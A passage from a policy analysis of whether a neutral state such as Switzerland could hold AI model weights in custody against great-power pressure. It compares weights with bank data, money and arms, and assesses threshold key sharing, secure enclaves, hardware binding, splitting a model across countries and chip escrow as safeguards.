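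The government's authority for this is open to challenge. It had previously advised that providing computing power is a service outside the export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, which suggests it once doubted that existing law was enough. WilmerHale calls the change a significant policy shift. But a good legal argument would help a custodian little if Nvidia chose to be cautious and withheld deliveries while the courts considered the case.

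### What Washington would still need from Bern

The United States would control the developer, the updates and much of the chip supply, so it would need the Swiss government's cooperation mainly over copies that had already reached Switzerland. Its demands would depend on whose model it was.

If the custodian held an American model, the United States would want it to stop serving somebody or to delete the file. It would have no reason to demand a copy, since it can get one from the developer. A rival such as China would be more likely to want a copy, and might prefer theft to a diplomatic request. If the deposit contained a Chinese model, the roles would be reversed. American agencies might want the weights to look for hidden weaknesses, and could press the Swiss by threatening their banks and exporters.

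If asked to enforce an order like the one in June, which excluded Swiss users too, the Swiss government would be helping to keep its own hospitals and companies away from a model on Swiss soil. The Embargo Act would give it weak grounds for doing so, because the June order was not a response to any state's breach of international law. The government would probably have to use its emergency powers instead. Both problems suggest that Switzerland would find a general ban easier to refuse than a ban aimed at one unpopular state, though it has never faced such a request.

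A temporary request would be harder to turn down because it would sound reasonable. American officials might say that someone had found a jailbreak and ask the custodian to delete its copy until the developer had fixed the model. The Federal Council has destroyed sensitive material after American pressure before, when it destroyed nuclear weapon designs in the Tinner case. But deletion would turn a short interruption into a long one. When the US government dropped the June order after 18 days, Anthropic could switch its models back on. A custodian that had deleted its copy would need a new delivery, which the government could delay.

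### How weights differ from bank data, money and arms

No government has yet made a demand about deposited weights, so the claims below about Swiss behaviour are inferences from the earlier cases. The physical differences are not in doubt.

| | Bank data | Money | Arms | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the host give it away and still have it? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| What happens while a dispute drags on? | Old records still prove old offences | It can earn interest | It ages slowly | Newer models overtake it |
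| What does the recipient need to use it? | Very little | A bank that will handle it | Trained soldiers and ammunition | Many advanced chips |

A demand to disclose a model is harder to refuse because the model can be copied without anything going missing from the vault, and a careful insider could erase the traces from the computer's records. The Swiss government could therefore give in without its voters or the depositor finding out, so fear of public anger could not restrain it. By contrast, UBS's clients learned about the handover within days.

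Because model weights can be copied, a denial demand is somewhat easier to refuse. The great power could never be sure that a deletion in Geneva had removed every copy, and Bern could reasonably ask why it should take the blame for a measure that might achieve nothing. This argument would be stronger if other countries also held copies.

Because models lose value over time, delay helps Switzerland resist a demand to disclose a model but does not help a depositor who has been denied access to one. If Swiss courts took two years to decide whether to hand over a copy, the great power would receive a model that its own companies had probably surpassed, so it might settle for something less or give up. Kenya could win every case about its right to a model and still receive an obsolete one, whereas Russia's blocked reserves have kept most of their value and Russia may one day get them back. A great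 power that wanted only to deny access would not need Switzerland to agree if the Swiss authorities took long enough to decide.

Because using a model takes so much computing power, fewer governments and criminals would want a stolen copy. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that someone who obtained a leading model would need the resources of a large corporation or a state to use it. This helps Switzerland little, because the states with enough chips are also those best able to threaten it. Switzerland would risk less by refusing a demand to deny others access to the models, but only because refusing would achieve less. It could keep the custodian open against Washington's wishes, but Washington could still cut off the custodian's supply of chips.

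Like arms, and unlike bank accounts, model weights could harm a third country if the host released them. Anthropic itself had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). This makes a great power's demands harder to refuse. A Swiss government that protected tax evaders could tell itself that the other country was only losing revenue. If it released a model against American advice and someone used the model to shut down hospitals, the government would have to answer to its own voters as well as to the victims.

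How long this argument stays strong depends on how good the models that anyone can download become. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and Solicitors Journal reports that the policy failed because people abroad could get the software freely, while American companies lost business. If open models caught up with closed ones, a great power would have little reason to press Switzerland over a deposited model.

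## What would make a neutral host harder to coerce?

A great power that wants a model released from a Swiss vault, or kept inside it, has to persuade only one government. Depositors could make this harder by spreading control over several countries, using hardware that limits what anyone can do with a stolen copy, or choosing a host that can retaliate. The mathematics for spreading control is decades old, but most of the hardware is unproven.

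### Splitting the key

The developer would first encrypt the weights, so that the file is useless to anyone without the key. The custodian could then store copies in ten countries without making the model easier to steal. Only the key would need protection, and it is typically just 32 bytes.

Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three hosts should be able to recover it. The developer picks another number at random, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. Each host receives the height of the line at one point. The heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19. Any two hosts can draw the line through their points and find its height at x = 0, which is the key, 7. A host that knows only its own point can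 draw a line from it to any height at x = 0, so every key is still possible.

To require three shares, the developer uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that no one can learn anything about the secret from the size of a share.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider the same technique for licences that AI chips would need in order to run. They note that the parties can choose almost any voting rule, but warn that if everyone must agree, every key holder has a veto, and destroying one of five sites would end all future licences.

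### Three hosts instead of one

Suppose a rival state demands the key, and each host gives in with probability 0.4 (an invented figure), whatever the others do. With a single host, the rival's chance of success is 0.4. If the key is split among three hosts and the rival needs every share, its chance falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. If any two shares are enough, its chance is 0.352, the sum of the chances that exactly two hosts give in (0.288) and that all three do (0.064).

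Now suppose a great power wants to stop a release to Kenya, and each host withholds its share with probability 0.4. If Kenya needs all three shares, every host must cooperate, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, so the great power blocks the release with probability 0.784. If any two shares are enough, at least two hosts must withhold to block the release, and the probability of that is again 0.352. Compared with using one host, requiring all three shares makes disclosure about one-sixth as likely but nearly doubles the risk of denial.

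The two-of-three rule reduces both risks only slightly, because 0.4 is close to an even chance. If each host gave in with probability 0.1, the rule would cut the risk to 0.028. If each gave in with probability 0.6, the rule would raise it to 0.648, so three weak hosts would be worse than one. Adding hosts lowers the risk slowly, and nine hosts with a threshold of five would still leave a risk of 0.267 if each gave in with probability 0.4.

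Kenya could also hold a share of its own. Suppose that rebuilding the key takes Kenya's share and those of two of the three hosts, and that Kenya would also give in to the rival with probability 0.4. The rival's chance of getting the key falls to 0.4 × 0.352, or 0.141, and the hosts can block Kenya no more easily than before. But if ten beneficiaries each held such a share, the rival would need only one of them to give in. At least one almost certainly would, so the rival's chance would return to about 0.35.

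### When one power can press every host

These figures depend on the hosts deciding independently, which is doubtful. The blacklist threat of March 2009 led Switzerland and four other countries to soften their bank secrecy within two days. If three hosts always give in together, they amount to one host, and every sharing rule fails with probability 0.4.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that the great power cares enough to press all three hosts hard, in which case they all give in. Otherwise, each gives in independently with probability 0.2. The probability that any one host gives in is still 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, but the probability that all three give in is now 0.256, four times the earlier figure.

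| Failure and sharing rule | Hosts decide independently | One chance in four of joint pressure | Hosts always act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival gets the key, one share enough | 0.784 | 0.616 | 0.4 |
| Rival gets the key, two shares needed | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.4 |
| Rival gets the key, three shares needed | 0.064 | 0.256 | 0.4 |
| Release blocked, one share enough | 0.064 | 0.256 | 0.4 |
| Release blocked, two shares needed | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.4 |
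| Release blocked, three shares needed | 0.784 | 0.616 | 0.4 |

Depositors could count the hosts that each great power can coerce, rather than guess probabilities. If a power can coerce m of the n hosts, the threshold k must be greater than m, or the power can rebuild the key. The other n − m hosts must also be enough to meet the threshold, or the power can block a release. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2m + 1, so each power must be able to coerce fewer than half of the hosts. With five hosts and a threshold of three, Washington could control two and Beijing another two, and neither could rebuild the key or block its release alone.

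It is unclear whether enough suitable hosts exist. Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all need dollar payments and American chips, so Washington could press all three at once. Brazil sells more to China than to the United States, but its banks need dollars too. An American developer would also have to accept that countries closer to Beijing held some of the shares. The threshold would protect the developer only as long as China could not obtain enough shares to reach it.

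Splitting the key among hosts might also change how each host behaves. A host with one share can truthfully say that it cannot deliver the model alone, which gives a great power less reason to threaten it. But the host could also decide that one share is harmless and hand it over under little pressure. The Swiss bank cases can't show which effect is stronger, because each bank held its clients' complete files.

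### Protecting the weights in use

Secret sharing protects a model in storage, but to run the model, someone has to rebuild the key and decrypt the weights. The whole model is then on a computer in one country, and the hosts would need some other way to stop that country's government from copying it.

The most developed method is confidential computing, which uses secure enclaves like those in Gretzinger's plan. Enclaves on recent Nvidia chips can prove to outsiders which program they are running. But Harack and colleagues caution that a state with physical access to the machines might still extract the data or change the program. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded state. This is a serious weakness for a custodian because the host's police could take the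 machines to a laboratory and work on them for months.

The outside proof also has a political weakness. Gretzinger concedes that it depends on firmware from Intel, AMD and Arm, and calls all three American, although Arm has its headquarters in Britain. Gretzinger estimates that an alternative based on open chip designs is five to seven years from production, and notes that researchers demonstrated physical attacks on Intel's system in 2025.

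*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial between cooperating parties. OpenMined put a model supplied by Anthropic and a set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute into a secure enclave. The institute could test the model without seeing its weights, and Anthropic could not see the questions. The test ran in under two hours. Both the model, GPT-2, and the questions were already public, so nobody had a reason to attack the enclave. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has less than a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

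Better hardware is still at the planning stage. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. A tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth in importance, and the proposed work is to design and build one. Some of the authors work for a company that sells AI security services, though the paper discloses this and was independently reviewed.

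Another approach would tie the weights to particular chips, so that a stolen copy would not run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think this is unlikely to withstand physical attack unless the chips are hardened. Harack and colleagues sketch one way to harden them. Each chip would sit in an enclosure whose tiny physical irregularities serve as the key, so cutting it open would destroy the key. Fuses inside would blow after the model was installed, so that nobody could install another. Their report calls this speculative, and it is unknown whether such an enclosure would survive ordinary wear.

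*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more radical option, chips with a single model built permanently into their circuits, which a company called Taalas already sells. They produce about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as ordinary AI chips. If a custodian sent such chips to Kenya in advance, no foreign government could switch off the model by closing a data centre. Copying a model out of silicon would also be much harder than copying a file. But Kenya could not update the model on these chips and would need new hardware for every new version.

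### Running one model in several countries

The hosts could also split the model so that no country ever holds all of it. Each country would run some of the model's layers and pass the intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart discuss a version with two sites. If each of the two hosts gave in to pressure independently with probability 0.4, a rival would get both halves with probability 0.16. But either country could stop the service, so the probability of losing it would be 0.64.

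Half a model also reveals more than a single share of a key does. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues used image recognition and computer games to test how much training it takes to restore a model with some of its parameters missing. The difficulty depended less on how many parameters were missing than on their type and position. A great power with many chips and good training data might therefore rebuild a model from the part it had seized.

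*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes changing a model's weights over time so that pieces taken at different moments do not fit together. The method assumes that no attacker or group of attackers has nearly as much computing power as the whole network needs. That may be reasonable for commercial rivals, but a custodian has to worry about the United States and China. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a stricter method that splits each parameter into shares, which the holders compute on together. Martic and colleagues proposed splitting the model into parts because they wanted a method that would scale better than computing on encrypted or shared values.

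Splitting a model across borders may also conflict with good protection against theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires each enclave that holds weights to be in a single building, with no direct network link to another enclave. Passing results continuously between Geneva and Nairobi would need such a link.

| Technique | What it would prevent | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
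| Threshold sharing of the key | One host releasing or blocking a stored model | Long established in cryptography, untested for AI deposits between states |
| Confidential computing | The operator reading the weights | On sale and tried with a small public model, doubtful against a state that holds the machines |
| Weights tied to one device | Use of a stolen copy elsewhere | Untested design |
| Model built into a chip | Easy copying and remote shutdown | On sale, untested as a safeguard for a deposit |
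| Model split between countries | One host seizing the whole model | Laboratory experiments, untested against a great power |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates of what is feasible. They expect most of the mechanisms they discuss to need years of research, even assuming political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks.

### Chips as a hostage

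Technical limits would make the deposit harder to misuse, but they would give the host no way to retaliate. An arrangement that Patell and Guest suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* might. To reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, the United States could place many of its own AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

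The paper proposes chips as the deposit partly because they can stay in escrow indefinitely. If the host had to return a deposit of money on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and break its promise. The right size is harder to settle. A small deposit would not deter the United States, and Congress would probably never approve one large enough to do so. Powerful AI might also make the United States so rich that a deposit that looks enormous today would become trivial.

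The most awkward problem is that a state strong enough to threaten others might take its chips back by force. As a partial solution, the paper proposes that the host destroy the chips as soon as it notices an attack on a rival, so that the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time. The paper describes escrow as speculative and says the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

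For a custodian, the same idea would work as collateral. An American developer might run part of its ordinary business on chips in Switzerland, and the deposit agreement would let the host stop them if Washington breached it by cutting off Kenya. Washington would then have something to lose, as it did not in the UBS case. But the Swiss government would have to be willing to use the threat, and the United States could respond with tariffs on watches and machinery. Destroying the chips would also leave Kenya without a model if the custodian were using the same chips to run it.

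Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could gradually move some of their computing power to neutral territory, at the same pace as each other. Each side would then have a growing reason to stay in the agreement. This seems more plausible than a large deposit by the United States alone, though it requires rivals that already want a deal.

### One Swiss seat or several hosts

Harack and colleagues consider a neutral state perhaps one of the best places for a data centre where rivals check each other's compliance. Both sides would inspect the building and its equipment, nothing would normally enter or leave without the consent of both, and each might keep the right to wipe the machines. Most of these safeguards could also apply to a deposit of model weights. But the supplier could easily use a right to wipe the machines to cut off Kenya, so the agreement would have to omit that right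 or require a spare copy elsewhere.

A single Swiss seat would also be simpler. It would need one treaty, one guarded site and one team of inspectors, and Switzerland already has laws and officials for hosting international bodies. With five hosts, the depositors would have to negotiate five agreements and check in each country that nobody had copied a share. Each release might also have to wait for the slowest government.

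The argument against relying on Switzerland alone is that everything would depend on one government, which reversed its position on Russian assets over a weekend. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a host can always seize a site by force, whatever the agreement says. They add that having several facilities in different countries would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown.

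War is another reason to spread the sites. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, reports that strikes on Gulf data centres in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting. He argues for regional and distributed infrastructure to protect states from wars they are not fighting. The same argument applies to a custodian of AI models, even if every host keeps its commitments.

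Spreading an institution over several countries does not by itself make it harder to coerce, however. Gretzinger would also use access to the European market to enforce the rules, so that the Swiss seat, the EU computers and the market could not capture one another. But the service would need both the Swiss body and the EU computers, so pressure on either could stop it, just as losing one share would under the rule that requires every share. A custodian could instead have its headquarters in Geneva and put duplicate computers and shares of the key in several countries, with a threshold that tolerates the loss of some of them.

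A host with leverage might resist coercion better than several weak hosts. The EU has a market of 450 million consumers and could answer tariffs with its own. But it is less neutral than Switzerland, since it designed most of the sanctions that Switzerland copied in 2022. The Netherlands has unusually strong leverage through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Yet the Dutch government has kept the best of these machines from China, as the United States wanted. Leverage helps only if a government is willing to use it, and a government willing to use it against the United States might also use it against a country whose models it holds, such as Kenya.

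Depositors could start with models whose weights are already public. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained copies, along with the machines to run them, because a government can restrict the distribution of open models too. In 2026 the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open models. A custodian could store open models without the supplier's consent if their licences allow it. With no secret to protect, every host could hold a complete, unencrypted copy, and any one of them could supply Kenya. If there were three hosts, a great power would have to stop all of them. Its probability of success would be 0.064 if the hosts decided independently and 0.256 in the example with joint pressure. Kenya would have a weaker model for as long as open models trail closed ones.
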